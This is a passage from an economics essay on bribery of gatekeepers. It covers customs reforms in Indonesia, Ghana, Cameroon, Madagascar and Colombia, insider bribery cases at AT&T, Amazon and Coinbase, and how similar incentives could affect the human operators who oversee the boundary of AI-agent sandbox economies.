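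Eleven days later Purbaya said that customs would probably survive. Ariesta (2026), in *Bea Cukai Batal Dibubarkan, Purbaya*, reports that the proposal to dissolve it and transfer its tasks to SGS would go no further. Putra (2026), in *Menkeu Purbaya Batal Bubarkan Bea Cukai*, gives the minister's reasons. Purbaya had moved staff around and put better people at the top, and fewer smuggled goods, such as used clothing, were on the market. Customs and excise revenue had grown by 3.4 percent in the first half of the year. Customs had also begun to use AI to monitor ports and to hold trucks that carried illegal goods, where before the trucks had gone free.

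This is weak evidence that bribery fell. Revenue can grow because trade grows or prices rise, and the total includes excise on goods such as cigarettes. If smuggled clothing is harder to find, the cause could be less bribery or more raids.

Purbaya also said that officials now knew they would lose the agency if they misbehaved. This threat does little to deter any one inspector, because a single bribe hardly changes the chance that the agency will close. It may even encourage bribery by making the job worth less. If an official with a $30,000 job rent and a possible $6,000 fine sees an even chance that the agency will close, the expected job rent falls to $15,000. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the smallest acceptable bribe then falls from about $1,900 to $1,100.

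SGS might not have prevented the Blueray case. An outside inspector could have recorded what was in the containers, whatever channel the customs software assigned them, but the convicted officials included the former director of enforcement, one of the people who would normally act on such a record. Replacing customs altogether would remove the reliance on its officials, but the firm would then hold the monopoly and the discretion, and the ministry would have to supervise it. The Trade Facilitation Agreement would probably stop Indonesia from returning to its 1985 model for valuing goods, though not from hiring a firm to work at its own ports.

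Events since July have not made the improvement any clearer. In late August the anti-corruption commission detained another customs official (Prasetya 2026, *Pejabat Bea Cukai Ditahan KPK atas Dugaan Korupsi, Begini Respons Purbaya*). By mid-September, when the president's deadline fell, Indonesia had a new finance minister, Suahasil Nazara. The customs director general was answering questions about a possible reshuffle, according to Wibowo (2026), *Dirjen Bea Cukai Buka Suara soal Perombakan Pejabat Usai Suahasil Jadi Menkeu*.

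Nazara's plan relies on the existing customs service. According to Antara News' *Minister outlines three strategies to bolster customs oversight* (2026), he wants more honest and competent field officers, X-ray scanners and software that flags changes to import declarations, and procedures that don't delay lawful goods.

The prison sentences of the three former customs officials became final in November (CNN Indonesia, *Putusan Inkrah, KPK Segera Eksekusi 3 Eks Pejabat Bea Cukai ke Penjara*, 2026). On 30 November the director general was still in his post, and Yudha's *Dirjen Bea Cukai* (2026) reported an estimate that 13.9 percent of the cigarettes in circulation in Indonesia, or almost 40 billion, were illegal.

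## Do better pay, performance contracts and computers make customs honest?

Indonesia decided in 2026 to reform its customs service instead of handing the work to a private firm. Governments that make this choice usually pay officials more, measure their performance or use computers to make some of their decisions.

### Ghana doubled police pay and bribes got bigger

In July 2010 Ghana moved its police, historically the country's worst-paid public workers, to a new salary scale that doubled their pay. One aim was to stop officers from taking bribes on the roads. Customs officers who stopped the same trucks got no such raise, and neither did the police in neighbouring Burkina Faso. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared Ghana's police with both groups.

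The data cover 2,147 truck trips between 2006 and 2012 on the road from Tema, a port in Ghana, to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. At each stop, drivers wrote down who stopped them, how long it took and what they paid. A driver typically stopped 16 times in Ghana for police or customs and paid just under $1 each time. Experts had checked every truck's papers before it left, so officers had little to overlook and most of the payments were probably coercive.

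After Ghana's police got a raise, they spent 19 percent longer pressing for each bribe, relative to customs officers, and took about 25 percent more per stop. The share of trucks they let go without paying rose from 10 to 19 percent, but they stopped each truck more often, so the number of bribes per trip stayed the same. By these figures, drivers paid the police two or three dollars more per trip across the country.

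The raise may not have caused the whole increase. Police bribes had been rising relative to customs bribes since 2008, and customs officers took smaller bribes after July 2010, which widened the gap. Even so, there is no sign that the raise reduced bribery.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the raise changed what officers felt they ought to earn. A taxi driver in Accra suggested this to them, saying the police had become "more important" people who needed the income to match. Suppose an officer earns $200 a month and collects another $100 in bribes, and a raise then lifts the salary to $400. An officer who only ever wanted $300 can stop taking bribes, but one who now expects $600 has to collect $200 in bribes, twice as much as before.

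The deal condition explains part of the pattern even if expectations didn't change. If each bribe carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing a job worth $10,000 more than the next best one, the smallest bribe worth taking is 50 cents. Doubling that $10,000 advantage raises the minimum to $1. The officer should then let drivers who would pay only 50 cents pass for free and demand more from the rest. The records largely fit this prediction. Bribes of one cedi (Ghana's currency) became rarer, while two-cedi bribes and free passes became more common. The deal condition doesn't explain why police stopped trucks more often.

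Higher pay can therefore still reduce corruption, but less reliably than the wage theory suggests. When officers are very unlikely to be caught, higher pay mostly raises the price of a bribe, and Ghana did not increase enforcement when it raised salaries. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption* describes the evidence from other studies as mixed.

The raise was also expensive. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang cite a report that Ghana's public wage bill grew by 47 percent between 2011 and 2012, as other public workers moved to the new scale.

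The Ghana study used customs officers only as a comparison group, so it did not test the effect of paying them more. The results from Maputo and Toamasina are not encouraging, since inspectors there were already among the best-paid public workers in their countries.

### Cameroon measures its inspectors

Cameroon tried to make dishonest work easier to notice. In February 2010 the director general of customs signed individual contracts with the inspectors in two of the seven customs offices at the port of Douala. One office cleared containers and the other cleared vehicles, and together they collected 76 percent of the port's revenue. *Reforming Customs by measuring performance*, by Cantens, Raballand and Bilangna, covers the first 13 weeks.

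The contracts set targets that managers could check in ASYCUDA, the customs software. Inspectors had to assess a minimum share of declarations on the day they arrived and recover a minimum share of extra duty by correcting false ones. An inspector judged only on speed could clear everything unchecked, and one judged only on fraud could hold up honest importers. The targets were based on the offices' median performance over the previous three years, so inspectors could not easily claim they were impossible to meet.

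Inspectors showed little interest in bonuses because they already kept 10 percent of any fine they imposed. The main penalty was a transfer to an office with fewer opportunities to earn, so an inspector could now lose a lucrative post for a poor record without anyone having to prove a bribe.

| First 13 weeks of the contracts | Container office | Vehicle office |
|---|---|---|
| Duties and taxes, compared with a year earlier | +1.5% | +26% |
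| Declared value of imports, compared with a year earlier | −3.5% | +30% |
| Revenue per declaration, compared with the previous three months | +5% | +10% |
| Revenue from corrected declarations, compared with the previous 13 weeks | +17% | +322% |
| Share of declarations that inspectors sent for a physical search and then corrected | Under 10% before, 42% in April | 0–5% before, 58% in April |

Clearance got faster. The offices assessed almost 90 percent of declarations on the day they arrived, compared with less than 80 percent before.

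The evidence on revenue is much weaker. Revenue at the vehicle office grew more slowly than the value of imports, and Cantens and colleagues say it is hard to credit the contracts there. The container office collected slightly more on a smaller value of goods, but a change in the mix of imports, rather than better enforcement, could explain this. The paper notes that imports of low-taxed goods, about a third of the total value, had fallen by 20 percent. If those goods paid 5 percent and the rest 25 percent, the change in the mix alone would have raised revenue by about 2.5 percent, more than the actual rise.

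Corrected declarations brought in only about 1 percent of the revenue of Douala's customs offices in 2009, so a 17 percent increase in them barely changes the total. For contracts to raise much revenue, brokers would have to declare their goods more honestly in the first place.

### How to meet a target without being honest

Some inspectors found ways to meet the targets without doing what they were meant to measure. Djeuwo, who ran the risk management unit at Cameroon's customs, describes several of them in *Using basic mathematics to fight corruption and bad practices* (2017):

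- Inspectors gave a declaration a status that the software read as released, although the importer still had no release warrant. This stopped the clock and gave the inspector time to negotiate.
- They met the target for corrections by adding token amounts of duty.
- They "corrected" declarations by embassies and government bodies, which did not owe the extra duty but still counted towards the target.
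- They cleared files quickly so that the software would send them more. Some handled at least five times as many declarations as their colleagues.

Djeuwo's team responded by adding or rewriting indicators, such as a minimum size for corrections. It also found that, over a year, some inspectors handled more than 80 percent of the files from the same importers or forwarding agents, a cruder version of the tampered assignments at Toamasina.

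A very high success rate can also be a sign that inspectors are searching too little. The contracts required inspectors to find a problem in one of every six declarations they chose to send for a physical search, and by April they were finding problems in about half. Cantens and colleagues report that inspectors had become cautious about ordering searches. An inspector who searches only when almost certain of finding something will let a lot of merely suspicious cargo through. The project team reworded the target because it feared that inspectors would stop ordering searches officially and carry them out at their own discretion instead.

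The contracts also displaced some of the bribery. They did not cover every office in Douala at first, so some traders moved their cargo to offices without contracts, where certain officials gave them preferential treatment. Other officials manipulated the software to keep particular agents' files, even when another office should have handled them. Customs staff called this "transhumance", after the seasonal movement of herds. Djeuwo says it stopped once customs punished those responsible, and that his team still checks for it.

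According to Djeuwo, by 2017 customs was still assessing almost 90 percent of declarations on the first day and regularly met a revenue target that had risen by 114 percent in 12 years. Growing trade and rising prices could account for much of that increase, which is about 6.5 percent a year. He also says that customs no longer ranked among Cameroon's ten most corrupt administrations. But ENACT, a research programme on organised crime in Africa, later reported that the agency was said to be the most corrupt. The landlocked countries of Chad and the Central African Republic had threatened to move their shipping to Togo because of corruption at Douala. None of these sources measured bribes, so it is unclear whether the contracts reduced them.

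### Madagascar's contracts and a doubling of revenue

Madagascar introduced similar contracts for 15 inspectors at Toamasina in October 2016. Here too, the main incentive was the threat of a transfer rather than the quarterly bonus. The threat was serious, because 15,000 people applied for 300 customs jobs advertised in 2017. The World Bank's *Customs Reforms in Madagascar* reports that customs moved six of the 15 inspectors after data analysis exposed fraudulent practices. It then advertised their posts to all of the country's inspectors, a first for Toamasina.

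The World Bank, which supported the reform, says that inspectors became less likely to hold cargo until someone paid a bribe. It also emphasises that customs revenue doubled in four years, but the contracts can explain only part of that. Revenue rose by 16 percent in 2015, before the contracts existed. Between 2014 and 2017 it rose by 63 percent, but it would have risen by about 40 percent if it had only kept pace with economic growth and inflation. It grew from 4.9 to 5.7 percent of national income, still a large gain for a poor country. Customs also changed other things in those years, including who assigned the inspectors.

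The contracts did not stop the tampering with assignments, which continued for another year until the outside contractor took over the random draw. The contracts may even have hidden the tampering, since the corrupt inspectors scored well on revenue and speed.

### Colombia puts import declarations online

Colombia computerised import transactions at its 26 customs offices one after another between 2000 and 2005. Laajaj, Eslava and Kinda (2017), in *Corruption, Custom Reform and Firm Growth*, explain that the technology could limit officials' discretion by reducing their direct contact with firms. The staggered rollout let them compare offices that had computerised with those that had not yet done so.

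Reported imports and tax collections rose substantially at the computerised ports. A later version of the study, *The Costs of Bureaucracy and Corruption at Customs* (Laajaj, Eslava and Kinda 2022), attributes almost 40 percent of the rise in imports to less under-reporting, meaning that these goods had already been entering without appearing in the records. It attributes the rest to new trade and cargo that importers had moved from other ports. The abstract of the version that the same three researchers published in 2023 gives the same three causes but omits the 40 percent figure.

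Importers in Colombia moved cargo towards the reformed ports, while some traders in Douala moved theirs away from the reformed offices. This difference makes sense if the bribes served different purposes. Traders who bribe officials to lower their duty have reason to avoid a stricter office, while those who bribe to avoid delays will prefer an office where officials have less power to cause them. Clearance times at Colombia's computerised ports also became more predictable, which makes it harder for officials to extract bribes for faster clearance.

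Such movements complicate the comparison because if $10 million of imports moves from an old port to a reformed one, the gap between the two grows by $20 million while Colombia's total imports stay the same. Laajaj and colleagues treat redirection separately for this reason, but treating the rise at a reformed port as a national gain would overstate the gain.

Prosecutions for customs corruption also fell, which could mean that there was less bribery or that it was harder to detect. The effect on local firms is clearer. Sales by manufacturers that imported goods rose by 5.2 percent, while sales by those in the same municipality that did not import fell by 3.9 percent. Small and medium-sized firms gained most, probably because the old bureaucracy had hurt them more than it hurt large firms.

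Computerised customs offices still have managers, who can be corrupt. In 2015 Colombian authorities arrested the former head of Cartagena's customs office and accused him of taking kickbacks from smuggling networks. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption and Trade Misinvoicing* (2022), investigators found that he had helped importers under-report goods by up to 50 percent and that his wealth had grown by 580 percent between 2003 and 2009. Much of this happened after Colombia had finished computerising its customs offices.

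The electronic system also took a long time to reach everyone. Colombia's tax and customs agency, DIAN, did not require all imports to the San Andrés islands to go through it until May 2026 (*A partir del 4 de mayo todas las importaciones a San Andrés*, 2026).

### Which decisions does the software take away?

| Decision | What the software does | Who can still get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing cargo after payment | In Cameroon, it abolished a release note that brokers had to collect from the inspector | An inspector who has not yet assessed the declaration |
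| Choosing the inspector | Sends each file to the inspector with the shortest queue, or draws one at random | IT staff and, at Toamasina, the port manager |
| Choosing cargo to search | Scores the risk and recommends a channel | An inspector who changes the channel, or anyone who can change the scoring rules |
| Accepting the declared value | Supplies prices for comparison | An inspector who ignores them |

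Abolishing the release note is the most complete of these changes, because officials can't take bribes for a step that no longer exists. The others still depend on people. For example, software that gives better advice helps only if the inspector wants to use it.

*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) examines how customs inspectors in Madagascar responded to better information. When inspectors received an outside estimate of a risky shipment's value, they were 21.7 percentage points more likely to report fraud, and tax collection rose by 5.2 percentage points. The researchers also ran a randomised trial that added detailed comments on possible problems to some high-risk declarations. According to the World Bank, the comments led inspectors to report more fraud but hardly raised revenue, especially on the shipments that should have brought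 in the most tax.

That is what one would expect if inspectors use the comments to catch small frauds and ignore them when a large bribe is available. An inspector can then report more fraud and improve their record without giving up the largest bribes. A manager who judged the software by the number of frauds found would overestimate how well it worked.

More accurate software would not have helped in Indonesia's Blueray case either if the firm paid for changes to the risk settings, as investigators allege. The number of trucks that Indonesian customs now holds with the help of AI would show how well the system finds smugglers, but not whether officials took money to let others through.

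Every change to the settings should leave a record that people outside the customs IT department check. Cameroon's managers caught several tricks by comparing the software's figures with what was happening at the port. For example, the software might show a declaration as released while the importer was still waiting for its release. The same check would have exposed the hidden declarations at Toamasina much sooner. Software makes these comparisons easy, but somebody has to make them regularly and be willing to act on the results.

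### Do whole-service reforms last?

Michael, Ferguson and Karimov argue in *Do Customs Trade Facilitation Programmes Help Reduce Customs-Related Corruption?* for changing everything at once, because changing one office or one rule leaves corrupt officials elsewhere free to obstruct the reform. Their evidence comes mostly from surveys that asked firms in Europe and Central Asia how often they bribed customs. Between 2005 and 2009, bribes became less frequent in Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bulgaria and Turkey and more frequent in Kyrgyzstan, Moldova and Romania. They see the two groups of countries diverging, but they also doubt the quality of the 2005 data.

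Georgia is one of the countries that raised public pay to fight corruption. In the 2009 survey, it had the smallest share of firms that usually or always bribed customs among the 24 countries that Michael and colleagues chart. But it ranked near the middle of a longer list of 30 countries by average frequency of bribes, so many Georgian firms may still have paid occasionally. A single year can't show whether customs had improved or whether the improvement lasted. A government that can reform a whole service at once also has unusual political support, which may matter more than how many things it changes.

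Madagascar has a longer record of customs reform. An earlier reform there covered the whole customs service. Doing Business, a World Bank project that compared business regulation across countries, reported that importing a container to the capital, Antananarivo, took three weeks less than before, that customs at Toamasina cleared goods within 72 hours, and that customs receipts doubled after 2005. The director general compared the change to moving from ox carts to a Rolls Royce.

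By 2014, fraud was costing Madagascar at least 30 percent of its non-oil customs revenue, according to estimates the World Bank cites. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate before the first reform, so fraud may have fallen and then returned, or never fallen much. Faster clearance and higher receipts don't show which happened, because corrupt inspectors may also clear goods quickly, and receipts grow when trade does.

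The contracts at Toamasina were the next attempt. After a new president took office in 2019, the government replaced the director general and several other senior customs officials. Customs extended the contracts to more offices but monitored them less, and the World Bank found that the threat of punishment was hardly credible by the end of that year. Key IT staff also kept their jobs. In WCO News' *Data-Driven Modernization*, Malagasy customs says it took its first steps towards performance measurement from 2016 to 2019, so measurement seems to have lasted better than the penalties.

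Inspectors could probably foresee this. An inspector deciding in 2018 whether to drop a corrupt broker had to weigh a performance contract that depended on one director general against a relationship that had already survived several reforms.

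## Have people who run digital gateways been bribed?

Phone networks and online marketplaces also employ gatekeepers. Outsiders have paid workers at AT&T to unlock phones from its network, at Amazon to reinstate suspended sellers, and at a Coinbase contractor to open customers' files. Computers recorded much of what the workers did, so these cases give some idea of whether complete records prevent bribery or only help to prove it.

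### AT&T: almost two million phones

AT&T, an American phone company, sold handsets at a discount or on instalments and locked them to its own network. Staff at its call centre in Bothell, Washington, could have a phone unlocked once the customer had met the contract terms. Muhammad Fahd, working from Pakistan, paid some of them to unlock phones for customers who had not. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* (2018), Fahd and his co-conspirators paid more than $1 million in bribes between April 2012 and September 2017.

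Most of the money went to a few people. The Associated Press's *Man sentenced to 12 years in $200 million phone-fraud scheme* reports that three workers received $922,000. One insider made $428,500, about $86,000 a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019).

The scheme unlocked 1,900,033 phones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme* puts AT&T's loss at $201.5 million in payments that customers never completed, or about $106 per phone. The bribes came to about 53 cents per phone.

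In spring 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made it harder for the bribed workers to unlock phones. Fahd then paid them to install software that submitted unlock requests from outside, using real employees' logins. Once the software worked, he no longer needed anyone to decide on each phone, which made the scheme closer to capture than to a series of separate bribes.

Engineers noticed a large number of unlocks from Bothell, according to The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network* (2021). AT&T found the software in October 2013 and identified several of the workers, who left the company. But Fahd began recruiting new ones in November 2014, and the scheme ran until September 2017. Police in Hong Kong arrested him in 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

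### Amazon: paying to get back into the marketplace

Amazon suspends outside sellers who break its rules, for example by selling unsafe goods or manipulating reviews. Some consultants who helped sellers appeal also bribed Amazon's staff. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020) reports more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten employees and contractors. Some of them reinstated suspended sellers, or approved appeals they had helped to write. Others suspended competitors of those who paid. The reinstated sellers and products later earned more than $100 million in sales.

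EcommerceBytes' *More Details about Consultant's Role in Amazon Bribery Scheme* reports from the court papers that two of the consultants discussed a $6,000 bribe for an employee to reinstate one seller, and that the employee did reinstate the account. One of the two, Ephraim Rosenberg, also made 33 payments totalling $18,650 to an employee in Seattle for confidential information about sellers. A suspended seller loses money every day, like an importer whose fruit is spoiling at the port. If the account normally earned $20,000 a month in profit, a $6,000 bribe would pay for itself in nine days.

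Much of the bribery bought information about why Amazon had suspended a seller. Amazon keeps a log of its reasons for suspending or reinstating each seller, which sellers cannot see, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020). Rosenberg's lawyers argued that many sellers could not find out what they had done wrong, and that Amazon staff began selling the log entries. Consultants used the entries to write better appeals, or sometimes to show that Amazon had made a mistake. The lawyers had reason to emphasise this because they were seeking a light sentence, but if they were right, some of these bribes were coercive, because a seller who had broken no rule was paying to recover an account that Amazon should not have suspended.

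The scheme lasted from at least July 2017 to September 2020. It is unclear what first drew Amazon's attention, but the company had fired several of the bribed workers in India by late 2018. According to the IRS (2022), the American tax agency, Rohit Kadimisetty, a former Amazon support worker who acted as a middleman, then left the scheme. He admitted responsibility for $100,000 in bribes, so the total was probably well above the prosecutors' minimum.

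The others carried on for almost two more years. The judge told Rosenberg, "You stopped because you got caught by law enforcement," according to the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine* (2023). The five defendants in the United States received sentences from probation to 20 months in prison.

### Coinbase: $200 a picture

Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, hired TaskUs, a Texas company, to provide some of its customer support from Indore, India. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, report that TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month. Hackers paid support workers for customer records. The records let criminals pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency, though they were not enough to get into an account directly. The breach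 affected more than 69,000 customers.

*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit against TaskUs. The plaintiffs allege that workers received $200, about a third of a month's pay, for each picture of a customer's account, and that one worker sometimes took 200 pictures a day. They also allege that team leaders and managers took part. TaskUs calls the allegations meritless and says it found only two employees who stole data.

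The plaintiffs' figures are hard to reconcile. *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named, Filing Alleges TaskUs Employees Earned $500K* (Digital Money Box, 2025) reports that they estimate the bribes at $500,000 or more. At $200 a picture, $500,000 would pay for only 2,500 pictures, but the plaintiffs say one worker's phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. Either the buyers paid for only some of the pictures, each picture showed several customers, or the bribes totaled much more than $500,000.

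The duration of the breach is also in dispute. Coinbase dates it to late December 2024, while the plaintiffs say the thefts began that September. TaskUs laid off 226 staff in Indore in January 2025. Security researchers quoted by the cryptocurrency writer Molly White believe insiders had access for longer, citing account records dated February 2025.

Coinbase says in its *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to customers, that its own monitoring detected the access and that it fired those involved before the hackers demanded $20 million in May 2025. It refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information. In December 2025 its chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

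### How similar were they to customs officials?

The three jobs involved different amounts of discretion. AT&T's rule left little to judge, since a customer had either met the terms or not, but workers could break it because the system accepted their requests. An Amazon employee deciding whether a seller's plan to fix a problem was good enough had more discretion, like a customs inspector pricing jackets. In such jobs, a bribed decision is hard to tell from a lenient one. Coinbase's support workers had to open customers' files to do their work, so improper access could look routine.

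In all three cases, the bribes were tiny compared with the sums at stake.

| | Total bribes | Value at stake | Bribes as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Over $1 million | $201.5 million lost by AT&T | 0.5% |
| Amazon | Over $100,000 | Over $100 million in sales by reinstated sellers and products | 0.1% |
| Coinbase | At least $500,000 (alleged) | $307 million in costs to Coinbase | 0.2% |

The Coinbase cost is the expense that the company reported in mid-2025, according to Fortune (2025).

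These shares look much smaller than the 7 percent of the duty saved that importers paid in bribes at Maputo, but they compare the bribe with the victim's loss or a seller's sales rather than with the payer's gain. The AT&T case allows a better comparison. Zeman (2015), in *AT&T Sues Former Employees Over Stolen Unlock Codes*, reports that a website sold the unlock codes for $10 to $50, so a bribe of 53 cents was between 1 and 5 percent of the price.

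Fahd's own share may have been smaller, because other businesses sold unlocks to the public and sent him lists of phones. Top Class Actions, a legal news site, reports that he had to forfeit $5.3 million. If he took in roughly that much, he spent about a fifth of it on bribes.

For the workers, even a small share could be worth far more than the job. Suppose a support worker in Indore earns $200 a month more than the next best job pays and expects to stay for three years, which makes the job rent $7,200. Selling 100 pictures at the alleged price would bring in $20,000. Under the deal condition, if the only penalties were dismissal and loss of the money, the employer would have to catch about 74 percent of such workers to stop the deal. Doubling the wage would help little. At $1,200 a month the job rent would be $28,800, and the required rate would still be 41 percent.

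Customs brokers and inspectors often meet every day, but these payers mostly had to build relationships from a distance. Fahd approached an AT&T worker through Facebook, paid early recruits to find willing colleagues, and once arranged for a worker to fly to Dubai to collect a bribe. According to GeekWire, AT&T believed that one of its workers had taken the job just to join the scheme. Some applicants to the American border agency similarly admitted that cartels had sent them.

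Former Amazon employees acted as brokers. Prosecutors say that Nishad Kunju took bribes as a support worker in Hyderabad until Amazon fired him in August 2018, and that he then became a consultant and bribed former colleagues who still had access to Amazon's computers. Similarly, some of Toamasina's brokers had worked in customs.

Distance also made punishment less certain. Kunju had still not appeared in an American court five years after Amazon fired him, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). But courts ordered the AT&T workers, who lived in the United States, to repay about $877,000, the difference between AT&T's total loss and what the judge ordered Fahd to pay. That is almost as much as the three main recipients earned in bribes.

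### Did complete records shorten the schemes?

AT&T's records seem to have helped prosecutors much more than managers. The company used them to count every phone and calculate its loss to the cent, which gave the judge a basis for ordering Fahd to repay $200.6 million. But the scheme averaged about 1,000 unlocks a day, mostly through one call centre, and AT&T took about 18 months to find the software and the workers behind it. In principle, comparing unlocked phones with unpaid bills each day would have exposed them much sooner, just as comparing two lists would have exposed the hidden declarations at Toamasina.

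The discovery in 2013 interrupted the scheme. More than a year passed before Fahd recruited new workers, and he had to find another way into the network. AT&T had removed the workers Fahd was paying, but he was still free and had customers.

A similar comparison would not have worked as well at Amazon, because a log can show which employee reinstated a seller but not whether the seller's promise to improve was credible. A manager could look for employees who reinstated the same consultant's clients unusually often, as the researchers did with brokers and inspectors at Toamasina. But some of the bribes were for Amazon's internal records themselves, which were valuable because sellers could not see them.

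The Coinbase case is the best evidence that monitoring can shorten a scheme. By the company's dates, the staff involved were gone within weeks, and even by the plaintiffs' account it took about four months. That was too slow to protect the customers. Customs can collect unpaid duty months after a container has left the port, but nobody can take back a customer's personal details once a criminal has them. Monitoring that detects a theft only afterwards is therefore less useful when the gatekeeper is guarding information.

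All three companies kept records, so these cases can't show how long the schemes would have lasted without them. A better test would compare similar offices before and after their employer began checking staff activity every day.

### The offers nobody reported

Like the port cases that reached court, these cases are a biased sample. Small schemes are harder to notice than one that unlocked two million phones, and companies can quietly dismiss a corrupt worker to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. The evidence is also uneven. Fahd and the five American defendants in the Amazon case pleaded guilty, but much of what is known about the Coinbase payments comes from plaintiffs whose claims TaskUs disputes.

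Nobody knows how many workers refused bribes. AT&T's lawsuit describes one offer that apparently failed, when a worker told a colleague she could earn $2,000 every two weeks by clicking on a link. By TaskUs's count, the two thieves were fewer than 1 percent of the 226 staff it laid off, but that share does not show how many would have taken a bribe. If the hackers approached 200 workers and two accepted, most of the staff turned down a bribe, but if they approached only two, the rest may never have received an offer.

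## Would the people who run an AI agent economy's boundary face the same incentives?

The bribed workers at AT&T, Amazon and Coinbase each guarded one company's system. If AI agents come to trade mostly with one another, someone will have to decide which of the agents' earnings and actions reach the ordinary economy. Few people do this work yet, and no published study appears to have measured bribery among them, so any answer about their incentives has to be inferred, mostly from customs and the digital cases.

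### Markets where AI agents trade

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that can act for its owner, for example by ordering goods or hiring other agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where such agents trade with one another. In one of its examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, and the other pays it in a virtual currency, which the first can spend on something its own user cares about more.

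A sandbox economy can arise by design, as when researchers build one to test agents safely, or without planning, as companies deploy agents that buy and sell. It can also be more or less permeable, depending on how easily value and its effects pass between it and the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the danger with the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden stock market collapse that researchers usually blame on automated trading. A similar crash among AI agents would do little harm outside a well-sealed sandbox, but it could spread to people's savings through a permeable one.

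Without deliberate action, they expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident. At the extreme, AI agents would take part directly in the human economy. Complete separation is not an option, because a sealed sandbox would be useless to people outside it. A special currency for agents would be a partial barrier, with some human oversight where owners exchange it for ordinary money. That exchange would be the closest thing to a customs post.

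*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sandbox in which designers define, monitor and gate every channel in and out, and people check an agent's consequential actions before they take effect. It calls the main difficulty the leakage problem. An agent market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel that allows this could also let harm out. Ports have the same difficulty, since closing one would stop both smuggling and trade.

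### Who would be a boundary operator?

A boundary operator is a person whose job is to approve, configure or audit what passes between a sandbox economy and the human economy. Current schemes for agent payments and identities already include some of these powers.

Visa's scheme is the most like a customs office. A company must become an approved participant and join Visa's agent registry before its agents can pay with shoppers' cards. It also needs Visa's approval to move from testing to certification, and again to go live. Shoppers normally set up a passkey, a login tied to their device. If that fails, the agent cannot buy anything for them unless its use case has specific approval to operate without one. Whoever grants that approval has much the same power as an inspector who can change a container from red to yellow.

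Visa also lets one company, called an "agent enabler", connect many smaller agent providers to its network. Like a customs broker, an enabler acts for many clients, so improperly approving one enabler could let them all in.

In April 2025 Mastercard announced that agents would have to register and pass verification before they could make payments for their users. It has since introduced a service for payments between machines, some worth fractions of a cent (Mastercard, 2026). Organisations set their agents' spending limits, which software enforces. According to Mastercard's product page *Agent Pay for Machines*, sellers can be paid in ordinary money or in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar.

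ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries on the Ethereum blockchain, has no such gatekeeper. Agents register themselves, and other registries collect feedback and independent checks of their work. Ethereum's specification does not cover payments. *AgentValve* (2026) dates the standard's launch on Ethereum's main network to January 2026.

| Power | Closest customs decision | Who holds it now |
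|---|---|---|
| Issuing identities to agents | Granting trusted-trader status | Visa and Mastercard, each for its own network; under ERC-8004, agents register without anyone's approval |
| Setting limits | Writing the rules that score risk | At Mastercard, the organisation that deploys the agent |
| Granting exceptions | Overriding a red channel | At Visa, whoever approves use cases without a passkey |
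| Converting earnings into ordinary money | Releasing the goods | At Mastercard, the seller chooses the currency of the payout |
| Auditing | Checking declarations after clearance | Under ERC-8004, independent validators who can rerun an agent's work |

None of these schemes has a real border, because agents spend the same money that people use outside them, or tokens tied to that money. Card network staff are currently the closest equivalent to boundary operators.

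### The prize grows and the salary does not

Suppose the agents in a sandbox economy earn credits, which their owners may convert into dollars only for approved purposes. A boundary operator decides each conversion request. One owner has $100,000 of credits that do not qualify and are worthless unless the operator approves them anyway. If caught taking a bribe, the operator would lose $250,000 in future pay and owe a $50,000 fine, a total stake of $300,000. By the deal condition, a detection rate of 100,000/400,000, or 25 percent, is enough to stop the bribe.

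The sandbox economy then grows tenfold, and so does the value of the typical request, but the operator's pay stays the same. Stopping the bribe now takes a detection rate of 1,000,000/1,300,000, or 77 percent. If the real rate is 5 percent, the operator's smallest acceptable bribe is about $15,800 in both cases, which is 16 percent of the first owner's potential gain and less than 2 percent of the second's. To stop the larger bribe at the old detection rate of 25 percent, the operator would need to have $3 million at stake.

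These figures are invented, and the result depends on how the economy grows. If ten times as many owners make requests of the same size, 25 percent is still enough to stop each deal. But one change to the conversion rules could cover every request, so the gain from bribing the person who writes them grows tenfold whether requests become larger or more numerous.

Bribing the people who run the boundary would probably gain little for now. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that more than 95 percent of agent payments on cryptocurrency systems are for software services and other machine infrastructure rather than trade between buyers and sellers.

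### Why the incentives might carry over

The deal condition is met whenever a person's decision is worth more to someone else than the job is worth to that person, whatever crosses the border. It held for the support workers who sold Coinbase customers' records.

The oversight that Tomašev and colleagues propose could even concentrate the temptation to take bribes. Automated overseers would enforce basic rules and flag anomalies, a second automated tier would place temporary holds, and human experts would see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. This is a sensible use of scarce attention, but these are also the cases with the most money at stake and the least clear rules, like a consignment of jackets with no published price. The human reviewers would see mostly valuable cases, unlike a customs inspector, who sees many small shipments and a few valuable ones.

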